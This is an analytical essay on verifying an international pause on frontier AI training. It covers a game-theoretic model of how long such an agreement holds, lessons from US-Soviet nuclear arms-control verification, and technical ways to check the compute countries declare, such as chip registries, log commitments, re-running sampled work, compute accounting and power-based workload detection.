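The planned length of the pause matters too. Gan's example is a 36-month pause, and he mentions an earlier scheduled restart as one remedy. He doesn't calculate how much earlier, but his numbers imply an answer. If the pause were due to end within 6.89 months after month 18.9, the follower could no longer catch up before the leader restarted on schedule. A pause of up to about 25 months might therefore hold to the end, while a 36-month pause would not. This estimate ignores whatever the follower would gain by narrowing the gap without closing it. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that it is still unclear which conditions should decide when the limits in such an agreement are relaxed, and the shrinking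 window is a reason to settle those conditions before signing.

### What moves the date

| Change from the main example | Last month in which the agreement is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
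| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Leader would get 55% of control in a race | 10.8 |
| Diffusion supplies 41% of the follower's progress, not 81% | 2.5 |
| Follower has the leader's compute but is six months behind | never |
| Equal rivals, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

The cost of monitoring has one of the largest effects. At half the cost, the agreement lasts until month 31.8, when too little of the pause remains for a breakout to succeed before the scheduled restart. At twice the cost, the agreement cannot start. Each month of delay in restarting shortens the response window by a month and the agreement by about four months. A leader that had dismissed its researchers or lent its chips to other projects might need much more than two months to restart.

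Matched safety research makes cooperation more valuable. In Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause, requiring the follower to do as much safety research as the leader cuts the risk of catastrophe by about a third. He applies the same cut to the 10% risk in the game, which raises the payoff of mutual restraint from 2.5 to 2.6. Breakout is then less tempting and both countries will pay more for monitoring, so a shorter window is enough to sustain restraint. But the safety research also has to be verified, and the benefit disappears if this raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27%.

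More closely matched rivals have less time to answer a secret advance. The follower in the main example depends heavily on diffusion, which fades as it catches up. Its own research does not fade, and it speeds up as the follower installs chips. If the follower had the leader's compute and did all its own research, it could close a six-month gap in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. An agreement would then be possible only if monitoring were much cheaper. At half the assumed cost, the critical window falls to 3.45 months, below the 4.4 months the follower would need.

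This is a serious problem for applying the main example to the United States and China. Gan's follower does only as much of its own research as 1.7% of the leader's compute would allow, which is very little for the leader's main rival. If China could do much more than that, month 18.9 is too late. Chris McGuire, a former US official, thought China was close enough behind to believe it could catch up, which would make it the more dangerous kind of rival.

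If the two countries are equally capable, either one moves ahead as soon as it cheats. If any lead were decisive, no amount of monitoring would deter a breakout, so Gan instead asks how large a lead would have to be. If a lead of 12 months of progress at full speed is decisive, the agreement is supportable until month 12.4, but if six months is enough, the agreement is never supportable.

Unequal stakes can move the date either way. If the follower expected the leader to win more than half of the control in a race, it would also expect a smaller share under the agreement. It would then have less to gain by cooperating and more by breaking out, so the agreement would end sooner. If the leader's share were only 45%, the follower would have more to gain by cooperating, and the agreement would be supportable until month 25.7.

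### When restarting is too dangerous

These results depend on the compliant country being willing to restart after it finds a violation, so R must be higher than S. In the main example, R is 1.0 and S is 0.6. But Gan sets the risks in the game to reflect how governments might see the stakes, and they are milder than those in his simulation, where a race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe.

Under the simulated risks, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than respond to a breakout, because restarting would probably end in disaster for both countries. Monitoring therefore cannot deter the follower, which has no reason to fear being detected. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly, and after 6.1 months the leader's threat to restart becomes credible. At the baseline monitoring cost, the agreement can then be sustained until month 10.4. For the first six months,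 it would need another deterrent, such as sanctions or a threat to the cheating country's data centres.

Assuming less danger doesn't solve the problem. When Gan assumes a 25% rather than 75% risk from developing AI at full speed, the threat to restart is credible from the first day, but there is less reason to cooperate. The agreement lasts until month 0.1, or month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much. In the previous section, greater shared danger made cheating less attractive, so weaker checks were sufficient. Here that is true only up to a point, because a government that fears a race too much can't credibly threaten to join one.

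### How far to trust the dates

The shrinking window is a more robust result than any of the dates. It needs only a follower with some research of its own, growing compute and frozen capabilities. The dates also depend on payoffs that Gan chose, and he says no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and control. If T were above about 3.9 instead of 3.2, with the other payoffs unchanged, the agreement could not start. But doubling the time it takes to develop the most advanced AI at full speed, from 18 months to 36, only moves the date from 18.9 to 19.1.

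The assumed growth in compute may be too fast, and slower growth would postpone the date. Doubling every six months means a fourfold increase each year, while Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that OpenAI's stock of compute has grown by a factor of about 2.2 a year. That estimate is in dollars, and a dollar buys more computing power each year, so the two growth rates are closer than they look. Epoch AI also expects growth to slow as larger projects take longer to build.

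Including several of the omitted factors would make the last supportable month earlier. The cost of monitoring in the game covers only resources, although inspections can also expose secrets. If the harm from exposure raised the total cost by about three quarters, from 27 to 47, there would be no agreement to begin with. The game also leaves out false alarms, which could start a race. The leader's own window stays at 12 months. If it shrinks as compute grows, and 12 months of full-speed progress by the leader is decisive, the last supportable month is 12.4.

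The definition of a decisive breakout probably errs in the other direction. Gan treats the leader's position as lost once the follower overtakes the leader's frozen models. Yet if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits all 36 months before restarting, the leader still reaches the most advanced AI in the model first, in month 39.6, because the follower has nobody to learn from once it is ahead and its own research is slow. If what counts is finishing first, this breakout would not be decisive. The short window therefore matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because the follower could use it for a cyberattack.

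A secret programme would also probably be much smaller than the one in the model, where the follower secretly resumes its full research effort. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040, assumes that inspectors locate nearly all chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the plan, reports the group's estimates that 1.5% of existing chips might stay hidden and that a project using them would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. However, *Additional research for Plan A* says the group's members had different intuitions about covert projects and that substantial uncertainty remains.

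With 1.5% of the follower's compute and no growth, Gan's equations give a catch-up time of about 33 months, almost three times his window but still far short of a decade. The two estimates have different end points, since drawing level with a frozen leader is easier than gaining a decisive advantage. But 33 months is probably too short, because the model assumes that diffusion requires no chips, whereas a small hidden project that stole the leader's best methods would still need the compute to use them. Locating most of a country's chips may therefore lengthen the window considerably, even if inspectors never find the rest.

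Finally, cooperation in the game is possible but not guaranteed. Even with enough monitoring, a country that expects its rival to race does better by racing too. The whole analysis also comes from a single working paper by Gan, which takes its account of AI progress from his own *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulation code, and says he checked all the output. Readers can verify the game with a calculator, but not the simulated risks.

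### If the agreement also limited compute growth

Because growing compute shortens the window, an agreement could limit that growth. Gan doesn't model such a limit, so its effect has to be inferred from his equations. If both countries stopped adding compute on the first day of the pause, the follower would need about 15 months to catch up, however long the pause lasted. A slowdown might be enough. Gan finds that if the follower's growth were halved, so that its compute doubled once a year, it would take 13.3 months to catch up at the start of the pause. If his calculation is extended to later dates, the window stays above the critical 6.89 months until after month 40, when the planned pause would already be over.

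However, countries would lose a lot by forgoing chips, because they also use them to serve customers. If a freeze lowered each country's payoff in the game by more than about 0.24, roughly a sixth of its gain from cooperating, the critical window would exceed the 12 months that Gan assumes for the leader, and the agreement could not start. The parties would also have to verify that nobody was secretly adding chips, since hidden growth would shorten the window again.

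*AI breakout time*, a September 2026 proposal on the forum LessWrong, would set the terms of a pause so that a country that cheated would need two to three years to reach dangerous capabilities. That target should leave governments at least one year to react even if the estimate is badly wrong. Countries could trade chips against capability, since pausing at a more capable model with half as many chips might leave as much time as pausing at a weaker one.

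The biggest doubt about a freeze on chips is whether the same chips would become more useful. Astral Codex Ten warns that with better chips and algorithms, training that now takes a data centre the size of a city might one day need only a university's hardware. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) offers some reassurance. In its model, investment in compute also drives progress in algorithms, so a compute slowdown slows both. But the model rules out AI that rapidly improves itself through software alone, which is one of the main dangers a pause is meant to address. If such self-improvement is possible, a freeze on chips would need limits on research as well. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes restricting dangerous research and capping the size of training runs.

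Plan A would instead let compute grow and try to make the growth reversible. The AI Futures Project calls chips that a pause keeps out of AI development "dry tinder", because they could fuel very fast progress once an agreement ended. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, compute built after the deal would be destroyed if the deal broke down. To make this possible, the plan would give the rival control of kill switches or put data centres in third countries. This could greatly reduce what a country gained from a breakout, but only if the other country detected it in time.

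## How two nuclear rivals verified their agreements

No country has tried any of these plans for pausing AI, but Washington and Moscow limited their nuclear weapons for half a century without ever being able to fully verify each other's compliance. They mostly limited weapons they could already observe. When they couldn't observe a weapon well enough, they either left it out of the treaty or accepted some uncertainty.

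### The 1963 test ban

In early 1963 the two governments were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to some of the doubtful sites. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that neither number came from a technical expert. Each was a government's judgement of how much doubt it could accept, and inspections also created opportunities for spying.

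Science could not settle the choice between three and seven inspections a year, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose instruments left 50 unexplained tremors a year and inspectors chose among them at random. If one tremor was a secret test, three inspections would have a 6% chance of finding it and seven would have a 14% chance. If five were secret tests, the chance of finding at least one would be 28% with three inspections and 55% with seven. The value of the four extra inspections therefore depended on how many secret tests Washington feared, which no instrument could measure.

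The governments also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, and the talks on a complete ban failed. The treaty they signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but not underground, where both countries kept testing for decades. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds no clear violation of the treaty. The main possible exception is the 1979 "Vela incident", for which there is mixed evidence that a member country tested a weapon.

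### SALT

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced the first caps on long-range missiles in 1972. The Soviet Union refused inspections because it feared espionage, so each side relied on national technical means, chiefly satellites. Satellites could detect missile silos and submarines in port, but not how many missiles were in storage or how many warheads each one carried. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), this was partly why the SALT I agreement capped launchers, meaning silos and submarine launch tubes.

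Both countries then fitted more warheads to each missile, which the cap on launchers allowed. SALT II, signed in 1979, dealt with this through counting rules that treated every missile of a given type as carrying a set number of warheads, however many it actually carried. It also required visible differences between some weapons so that each country could tell them apart by satellite.

The parties promised not to obstruct each other's national technical means or hide treaty-limited weapons from them. But they kept the right to block intelligence gathering on other subjects. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, notes that this made the line between legitimate checking and spying sensitive.

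Satellites alone left many disputes about compliance unresolved. President Reagan accused the Soviet Union of using former missile sites in breach of SALT I and of exceeding the limits in SALT II, which the United States never ratified. Each side accused the other of building radars forbidden by the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The best-known case was a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk. The physicist David Hafemeister, in *Presidential Report to the Congress*, calls it a clear violation with no military significance, because it would have been little help in shooting down American missiles. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*, which gives the view of conservative critics, lists missile-tracking radars and a new Soviet missile, the SS-25, as the most serious examples of militarily significant violations. Americans on both sides of the debate could agree about what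 the Soviets had built and still disagree about whether it was dangerous.

### The INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. A total ban is easier to check than a cap, because a single missile proves a violation. The Soviet Union accepted the inspections it had refused under SALT. Each side reported where all its missiles were, and the other side's inspectors visited those sites to count them.

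The treaty also allowed permanent monitoring at missile plants. About 30 American monitors lived beside the Soviet plant at Votkinsk. They never went inside, but they watched the perimeter and checked anything leaving that was large enough to contain a banned missile, using an X-ray scanner if necessary. By the end of May 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles.

Most of the violations Washington recorded in those years were minor. Inspectors found two missiles that the Soviets should have removed from a base, and for ten days in March 1990 the Soviets refused to let the Americans X-ray missiles leaving Votkinsk. The two governments settled most of these disputes by changing procedures.

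They had more trouble with missiles that the United States did not know about. In early 1990 East Germany announced that it was scrapping its SS-23 missiles, which the treaty covered. Washington then learned that the Soviet Union had supplied 72 of them to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria, which were not parties to the treaty. American negotiators had not asked about such arrangements, partly because they did not want to discuss missiles that the United States shared with West Germany. Washington concluded that Moscow had negotiated in bad faith and probably violated the treaty. Still, the undisclosed missiles amounted to only about 4% of the number destroyed.

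A later violation, Russia's development of a banned cruise missile called the 9M729, did more damage. The Obama administration began raising the issue in 2013, and Russia repeatedly denied the violation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. The United States withdrew from the treaty in August 2019. The Foreign Service Journal (2020) partly blames the end of on-site inspections in May 2001, which the treaty had scheduled for ten years after the last missile was eliminated. More inspections might not have helped, though, since inspectors could visit only declared sites.

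Baker tentatively judges that American monitoring was adequate. The United States first accused Russia of a violation about five years after Russia began developing the missile, but apparently two years before testing ended. Five years after that accusation, Russia had reportedly deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles. The United States therefore had time to respond, but it did not bring Russia back into compliance.

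### START and New START

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in 1991, again limited long-range weapons, allowing each side 6,000 warheads on 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers. It provided for data exchanges, inspections and access to telemetry, the signals a missile transmits during a test flight. The other side could use these signals to work out how many warheads a type of missile could release.

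The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Capability of the United States to Monitor Compliance With the Start Treaty* (1992) reports that American intelligence could count deployed silo missiles, submarine missiles and bombers almost perfectly. It could not tell how many warheads a particular missile carried, so the treaty gave each side ten inspections a year to check. The biggest gap was in counting mobile missiles in storage. The Director of Central Intelligence could "neither confirm nor refute" the Soviet figures, and would say only that the Soviets had probably not hidden several hundred or more.

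Washington had accepted some of this uncertainty in exchange for other things it wanted. Its negotiators had asked for permanent monitoring at the plants that made rocket motors, which would have made hidden missiles easier to rule out, but they gave this up for concessions on two American bombers. They also kept cruise missiles launched from ships and submarines out of the treaty, both because they could find no verifiable way to limit them and because the United States was ahead in the technology and wanted to keep it.

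The committee accepted the gaps largely because the Soviet Union had just collapsed. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed forces, saw little military reason for Russia to cheat. The committee wrote that the same gaps would have caused much more concern if the Soviet Union had still been united and aggressive. START came into force in December 1994, according to the US State Department's Office of the Historian, and seven years later the US government announced that the parties had met the treaty's final limits.

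New START, signed in 2010, cut the limits to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It dropped the permanent monitors, whom officials reportedly considered expensive and not very useful, and replaced the complicated counting rules with direct counts. During an inspection, the host opened the front of a missile and laid a soft cover over the warheads so inspectors could count them without seeing their design. The treaty did not limit stored warheads or short-range weapons, although each country has about 4,000 warheads in all.

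Successive American governments found Russia in compliance with New START for most of the treaty's life. Moscow complained that the United States had excluded 56 submarine launch tubes and 41 bombers from its count by calling them "converted", and that the United States was 101 launchers and bombers over the limit, according to *The New START Treaty* (2026) by the Russian state news outlet Sputnik.

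Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation, saying he could not admit American inspectors while the United States and its allies openly sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine. Russia also stopped sending data, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026), but both governments said they would keep to the limits. For the next three years, until the limits ended, the agreement therefore rested on national technical means and each government's promise. This suggests that weak checks can be enough for a while, although three years is little time to build many new missiles.

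New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the United States and Russia without limits on their nuclear arsenals for the first time in over fifty years. They had not agreed on a replacement because they disagreed about which countries it should include. Putin had offered to observe the limits for another year, but President Trump wanted a new treaty that included China, whose arsenal, by the US government's count, has grown from just over 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600. China refused, and Russia said that Britain and France should then be covered too. Russian and American negotiators agreed in Abu Dhabi that talks should begin soon, according to KSAT's *Russia and US discussed nuclear arms and agreed talks need to start* (2026), but the Kremlin ruled out an informal extension. In late September its spokesman was still complaining that the talks should have begun "yesterday" (*Kremlin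 Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026)).

### How much doubt is acceptable

American officials spoke of "adequate" verification in the 1970s and "effective" verification in the 1980s, and meant much the same by both words. The negotiator Paul Nitze gave the best-known definition at the Senate hearings on the INF Treaty: if the other side broke the limits in a militarily significant way, the United States should find out "in time to respond effectively and thereby deny the other side the benefit". The Secretary of State repeated this at the START hearings in 1992 and added that verification should reveal patterns of small violations.

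Nitze's standard allows small violations to go unnoticed but is strict about large ones. In *Getting Out of the Starting Block* (1989), the former US arms control official Sidney Graybeal set a lower standard for START. He thought verification should deter militarily significant violations, and that disputes about verification should not obstruct major cuts in weapons. In Gan's model of an AI pause, monitoring just good enough to deter a breakout would meet Graybeal's standard but would fail Nitze's, because most breakouts that a country attempted anyway would succeed.

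Both standards also depend on what counts as militarily significant. The Joint Chiefs declined to say how many hidden missiles would be significant under START. The Senate committee would have preferred a number, ideally set before the intelligence agencies described how Russia might cheat. Without a number set in advance, officials could decide what was significant after learning which violations they were likely to miss.

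The political scientist Nancy Gallagher argues that this sort of choice is unavoidable. In her history of nuclear verification, as Daley recounts it, instruments and error rates limit the range of reasonable views, but politicians decide how much of the remaining risk to accept. For example, a country could muffle an underground test by setting off the bomb in a large cavity. Opponents of a complete test ban assumed that this would be easy and said that any chance of it ruled out a treaty. Supporters stressed how hard it would be and the consequences of being caught. Both sides relied partly on technical claims, but the science alone didn't determine either side's standard.

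Another dispute concerned the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped the size of underground tests. In 1987 six American agencies split three to three on whether the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the cap, and President Reagan broke the tie by announcing a "likely" violation. The accusation depended on how the agencies corrected for differences between the rock at the Soviet and American test sites, and their corrections had made Soviet explosions look too large. Hafemeister, who worked on the issue at the State Department, believes that politics influenced the accusation, because it relieved the pressure on Washington to accept a complete test ban. The United States withdrew it in 1990, but only after the Soviet Union had let Americans take measurements at its test site that settled the dispute.

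Governments limiting AI training would likewise need to decide how large a secret training run has to be before it matters, how likely inspectors must be to find it, and how soon they must find it. If they left these questions until after signing, opponents could treat every imaginable evasion as proof that the agreement was unverifiable.

### What preparation would take

Baker, who did most of his research as a contractor for OpenAI, asks whether the nuclear record gives grounds for optimism about verifying AI agreements. He considers only training that needs very large numbers of specialised chips. He imagines chips with built-in verification features, such as a tamper-evident log of their activity, and inspectors who would check that these features were present and working. For each major obstacle, he looks for a nuclear agreement that overcame one at least as difficult.

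He notes that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their missile bases were, so countries might also agree to disclose their data centres. His rough calculations suggest that inspecting data centres would cost less than, or about as much as, the inspections that countries accept from the IAEA. The IAEA budgeted about $150 million for verification in 2022. AI companies have built many more data centres since he made his estimate, so it may now be too low.

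His optimism depends on two kinds of preparation. Researchers would have to develop ways of checking chips that are secure and affordable and that do not expose the owner's data or software. Governments would also need to set up a limited system early, with legal powers to expand it quickly when they have the political will. The strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones. Moscow and Washington began with satellites, then accepted inspections for medium-range missiles, and only later for the long-range missiles that mattered most.

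That progress was slow. Fifteen years passed between SALT I and the INF Treaty, and another seven before START came into force. In Gan's main example, countries can sustain an AI pause for about 19 months, which is too short to build up verification at the nuclear pace once the pause has begun. Daley recommends that scientists, AI companies and government agencies start joint tests before negotiating positions harden. He cites a group of scientists who spent two decades developing methods to verify a complete nuclear test ban before governments agreed on the treaty, and says AI would need much shorter cycles.

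The record is also limited as evidence that verification works. According to Baker, the strongest verification system for each type of nuclear agreement has had no known major failure. But he adds that neither Washington nor Moscow seems ever to have tried to keep far more long-range weapons than the treaties allowed, so nobody knows how well the checks would have worked against a determined attempt to cheat. The two governments also tended to leave out of their treaties whatever they could not verify, which makes the record look better than if they had tried to limit everything.

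### Where AI training differs

Missiles are easy to count, and a nuclear missile has no civilian use. Chips can also be counted, and Baker notes that their supply chain is more concentrated than uranium's. But a missile over the limit is a violation wherever it is, while a chip breaks a training limit only if someone uses it for a banned run. Inspectors would therefore have to find out what the chips had been used to compute, which nuclear inspectors never had to do.

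Counting rules could avoid this problem. Just as SALT II assigned each missile a fixed number of warheads, an AI agreement could treat every data centre as if it spent all its time on training. Inspectors would then only have to count chips. However, the rule would also restrict chips that serve customers, whereas counting missiles at their maximum did not harm any business. Permanent monitors would be of little use at a data centre because a trained model can be sent out over a network. Baker suggests putting them at chip factories instead, because chips are physical objects that have to leave through a gate.

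The most important difference may be how much a country gains from a single violation. If Russia had hidden 150 single-warhead missiles under START, it would have added 2.5% to its 6,000 permitted warheads. The United States would still have had thousands of warheads to retaliate with, so Russia would have gained very little. In the earlier one-shot game, this means T was only slightly above C. With T = 3.1, C = 3 and R = 1, a 5% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 had no verification measures of its own, and American intelligence doubted that it could confirm Russian compliance after START ended. But it expected Russia to comply because keeping the extra weapons was expensive.

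A small number of hidden chips, like a small number of hidden missiles, can't do much. A training run that takes 10,000 chips 100 days would take 1,000 chips almost three years. But unlike a missile, a secretly trained model can be copied onto every chip the country has declared. If that model were much better than anything the other side had, one violation could be decisive. Daley therefore warns that inspectors who find a banned run only after its developer has copied the model can report the violation but can't give advance warning of it.

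Countries restraining AI would also lack the protection that large existing arsenals gave the nuclear rivals. A country that discovered hidden missiles could rely on its existing weapons while it decided what to do, but one that discovered a secret training run would have to restart its own programme and might need months to catch up. That delay would be less dangerous if leads in AI tended to be small and temporary, as Daley assumes when he proposes that rivals warn each other of large runs. An agreement could also reduce the danger through terms designed to give a long breakout time, as the LessWrong proposal would.

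## Checking the computing power that countries declare

Suppose two countries have banned training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, and one of them declares a data centre with 10,000 AI chips. The other country's inspectors want to know what those chips computed over the past 100 days, while the owner wants to keep its models, data and code secret. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) breaks the inspectors' task into four parts. They must check that the country did the work it declared, that this work was allowed, that the declared chips did no other large job, and that the country has no large undeclared collection of chips. Inspectors can do the first three checks at the declared site, but the fourth requires different methods.

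### Counting and sealing the chips

The country first reports where the data centre is and lists each chip's identification number in a registry. Inspectors then visit and check a random sample of chips against the list. Between visits, cameras and guarded gates would show whether anyone had removed, added or altered chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that governments could have most of this running within a year or two, because it needs access more than new technology. Seals that reveal tampering with the chips themselves might take one to five years.

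Chips could also report their location by answering signals from servers around the world. The delay in each answer would show roughly how far the chip was from the server. This requires no visits, but each chip has to prove its identity with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could make another device answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips protect their keys well enough against a determined state. They think a working system would take two to four years.

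The count also gives a maximum for the computing the chips could have done, here 10,000 chips × 24 hours × 100 days, or 24 million chip-hours. This maximum is too low if the chips are faster than the country claims, which is possible when the chip designer is working with the government. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the chips with others of known speed, or taking a few apart and examining them under a microscope.

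Scher and Thiergart warn that inspectors may need to monitor small data centres, because distributed training, which splits one run across several sites, is improving. They think this may include sites with a few thousand chips, or even a few hundred. Monitoring sites this small would add a lot of work for inspectors.

### Fixing the records in advance

The operator of the data centre keeps a log of what the chips do. For a training run, the log contains the code, the data, the settings and checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameters saved along the way. Giving inspectors the log would give them the model, so the operator instead gives them a cryptographic commitment, which is a short string of characters calculated from the log. Nobody can work out the log from the string, and changing even one character of the log would produce a different string. If the operator later shows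 the log to a trusted computer, it can recalculate the string and confirm that the log is the original.

A commitment proves that nobody has edited the log since the operator committed to it, but an operator can also commit to a false log. The operator therefore has to commit to each part of the log as the work proceeds, before knowing which parts the inspectors will check. The inspectors also need a reason to believe that the log describes what the chips did.

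*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes two ways to connect the log to the chips. One uses confidential computing, a feature of some recent AI chips that hides code and data from outsiders and lets the chip sign a statement of which program it ran. The other puts simple, jointly inspected devices into the data centre's network to make commitments about all the traffic. These devices don't need to be as advanced as AI chips, so rivals could more easily inspect them or build them together.

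*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, a conference paper from June 2026, develops the network approach. The verifier records a fingerprint and a time for everything that enters or leaves the data centre. When asked, the operator has to show that its declared work accounts for the recorded traffic. Storing fingerprints saves space, because the full traffic on a fast link between servers would fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds.

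The method works only if the verifier monitors every way in or out. Harack and colleagues point out that this gets harder as transmitters shrink, because the owner has to prove that none is hidden anywhere in the building.

### Running samples of the work again

To test whether the log is accurate, inspectors choose parts of it at random and repeat the computation. They start from one checkpoint, run the logged code on the logged data, and see whether they arrive at the next checkpoint. When the logged work is answering users' requests, they rerun a sample of those requests through the declared model and compare the new answers with the original ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* includes this kind of check in its draft treaty.

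Suppose the log divides a training run into 1,000 segments, and inspectors re-run 30 of them chosen at random. This would take 3% of the original computation. If a tenth of the segments were false, the inspectors would have a 96% chance of picking at least one false segment. If only one segment were false, the chance would be 3%.

A match shows that the declared code and data produce the declared result. It doesn't fully prove that the operator did the work, because someone might construct a false log that passes. Baker and colleagues want additional tests. The verifier could require the operator to start from random parameters and use the training data in a random order, which would make it much harder to build a log around a chosen result. It could also test whether each checkpoint does unusually well on the data the model had just been trained on, as a model in training normally does.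 Tests that need little enough computing power to run on every segment would help most when only one or two places in the log are false.

Researchers had done only limited experiments on these tests by 2025, and nobody had proved that they would stop new kinds of forgery. The tests also have a known gap in reinforcement learning, where a model often generates its own data during training, so the operator can't put the data in a random order beforehand.

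Even accurate logs may not exactly match the results inspectors get when they rerun the computation. The same program can give slightly different numbers on different chips, or even on the same chip, so inspectors need to allow a margin of tolerance. Baker and colleagues report that in some training experiments this natural variation was small compared with the signs of cheating. For inference, operators can apparently remove most of this variation with little overhead.

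### Compute accounting

Re-running shows whether the declared work is real but can't show that the chips did nothing else. For that, the inspectors compare the declared work with the ceiling from the chip count. This is compute accounting. They convert each training run into chip-hours:

chip-hours explained = declared FLOP / (peak FLOP per chip-hour × share of the peak achieved)

A chip that can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and achieves 40% of that performs 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. With invented figures for the 100 days, the account might look like this:

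| Use | Chip-hours (millions) |
|---|---|
| Training run of 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 5 |
| Serving users | 17 |
| Switched off for repairs | 1 |
| Unexplained | 1 |
| Total capacity | 24 |

The unexplained million chip-hours would be enough for 1.44 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a seventh of the banned amount, so this data centre could not have hidden a banned run in the gap. But seven data centres with the same gap could barely exceed the limit if they could train one model together, and so could one data centre that saved its progress and continued for 700 days. The verifier therefore has to add up the gaps across the whole country and over time.

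The share of peak performance that the chips achieve is a bigger problem, because it depends on the work, the chips and the engineers' skill. Baker and colleagues give a range from below 1% to around 90%. If the operator in the example really achieved 50%, the declared training run took only 4 million chip-hours, which leaves another million for something else. The verifier could guard against this by assuming 50% for everyone, but an honest operator that achieved 40% would then appear to have 2 million unexplained chip-hours instead of one. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help such operators become more efficient, perhaps with compensation, since the help would transfer some technology. The 17 million chip-hours of serving users leave even more room for error. If the operator could have answered the same requests in 10% less time, 1.7 million chip-hours would be available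 for other work.

The inspectors could instead use electricity meters to estimate how many operations the chips performed. But chips often repeat calculations during training, because this can be more efficient than storing the results. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run declared as 10²⁵ FLOP in which the chips actually performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. The extra operations could be innocent repetition or a hidden job half as large as the declared one. An agreement could cap repetition, but a strict cap would make training less efficient. The number of operations per unit of electricity also varies with the type of work and the temperature.

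With margins this wide, compute accounting is better at ruling out very large violations than small ones. The same percentage of unexplained capacity would become more dangerous as algorithms improve and countries install more chips.

### Telling training from serving users

A verifier might not need the code if training and inference looked different from the outside. During training, many chips work in step. They process a batch of data, exchange corrections and update the parameters, then start again, so their power use follows a regular cycle. Inference handles separate requests and doesn't update the parameters.

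In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) tested whether power use reveals what kind of computation a chip is running. They used a single Nvidia H200, a common AI chip, and measured its power ten million times a second. Their 930 five-second recordings covered 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other computation with 97% accuracy, including for models it had not seen before. Training was especially easy to recognise because it updates the model's parameters.

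The two researchers then altered the training programs in four ways to make them look like inference. After they strengthened the classifier against disguises, it caught at least 99% of the training under three of the four, even though it had not seen the disguise being tested. This is the most encouraging laboratory result for workload verification, but it involved one chip, and a government could try many more disguises.

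A more basic limit is that a power meter can show that a pattern resembles training, but not that the work produced a model. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (October 2026) tested three classification rules on what appear to be simulated recordings. Every rule mistook five kinds of work that involved no training, but drew power in a similar rhythm, for training at least 97% of the time. In one of them, a model was answering requests that arrived in regular waves. The paper also argues that a decoy could fool a fast sensor of the kind Gargiulo and Kulp used.

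Even a small error rate would produce many false alarms across thousands of chips. If a monitor checked each of the 10,000 chips once a day and misclassified inference as training 3% of the time, it would flag 300 chips a day in a compliant data centre. Inspectors could reasonably treat a flag as a reason to re-run some of the work, but not as proof of a violation.

Two other papers try different measurements. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses readings that the chips already produce, so it needs no added sensors and doesn't slow the work, but the verifier would have to trust that nobody had altered the readings. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026) addresses the narrower question of whether the current a chip draws fits the work its operator declared. That is probably easier than identifying unknown work, because the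 verifier knows what to expect.

Scher and Thiergart suggest a similar approach that could be ready within two years. An inspector would read the code once, confirm that the chips were running approved work, and record their power use and network activity. After that, the inspector would need to see the code again only if the pattern changed. They think that without this first look, a country could disguise training with a fairly small loss of efficiency, perhaps 20%.

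### Limiting the links between chips

Inspectors could also limit what the chips can do. A very large training run needs thousands of chips that constantly exchange corrections to the model, while a few dozen to a few hundred closely connected chips can run a model for users. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose dividing a data centre into pods of, say, 128 chips, with fast links within each pod and slow links outside it.

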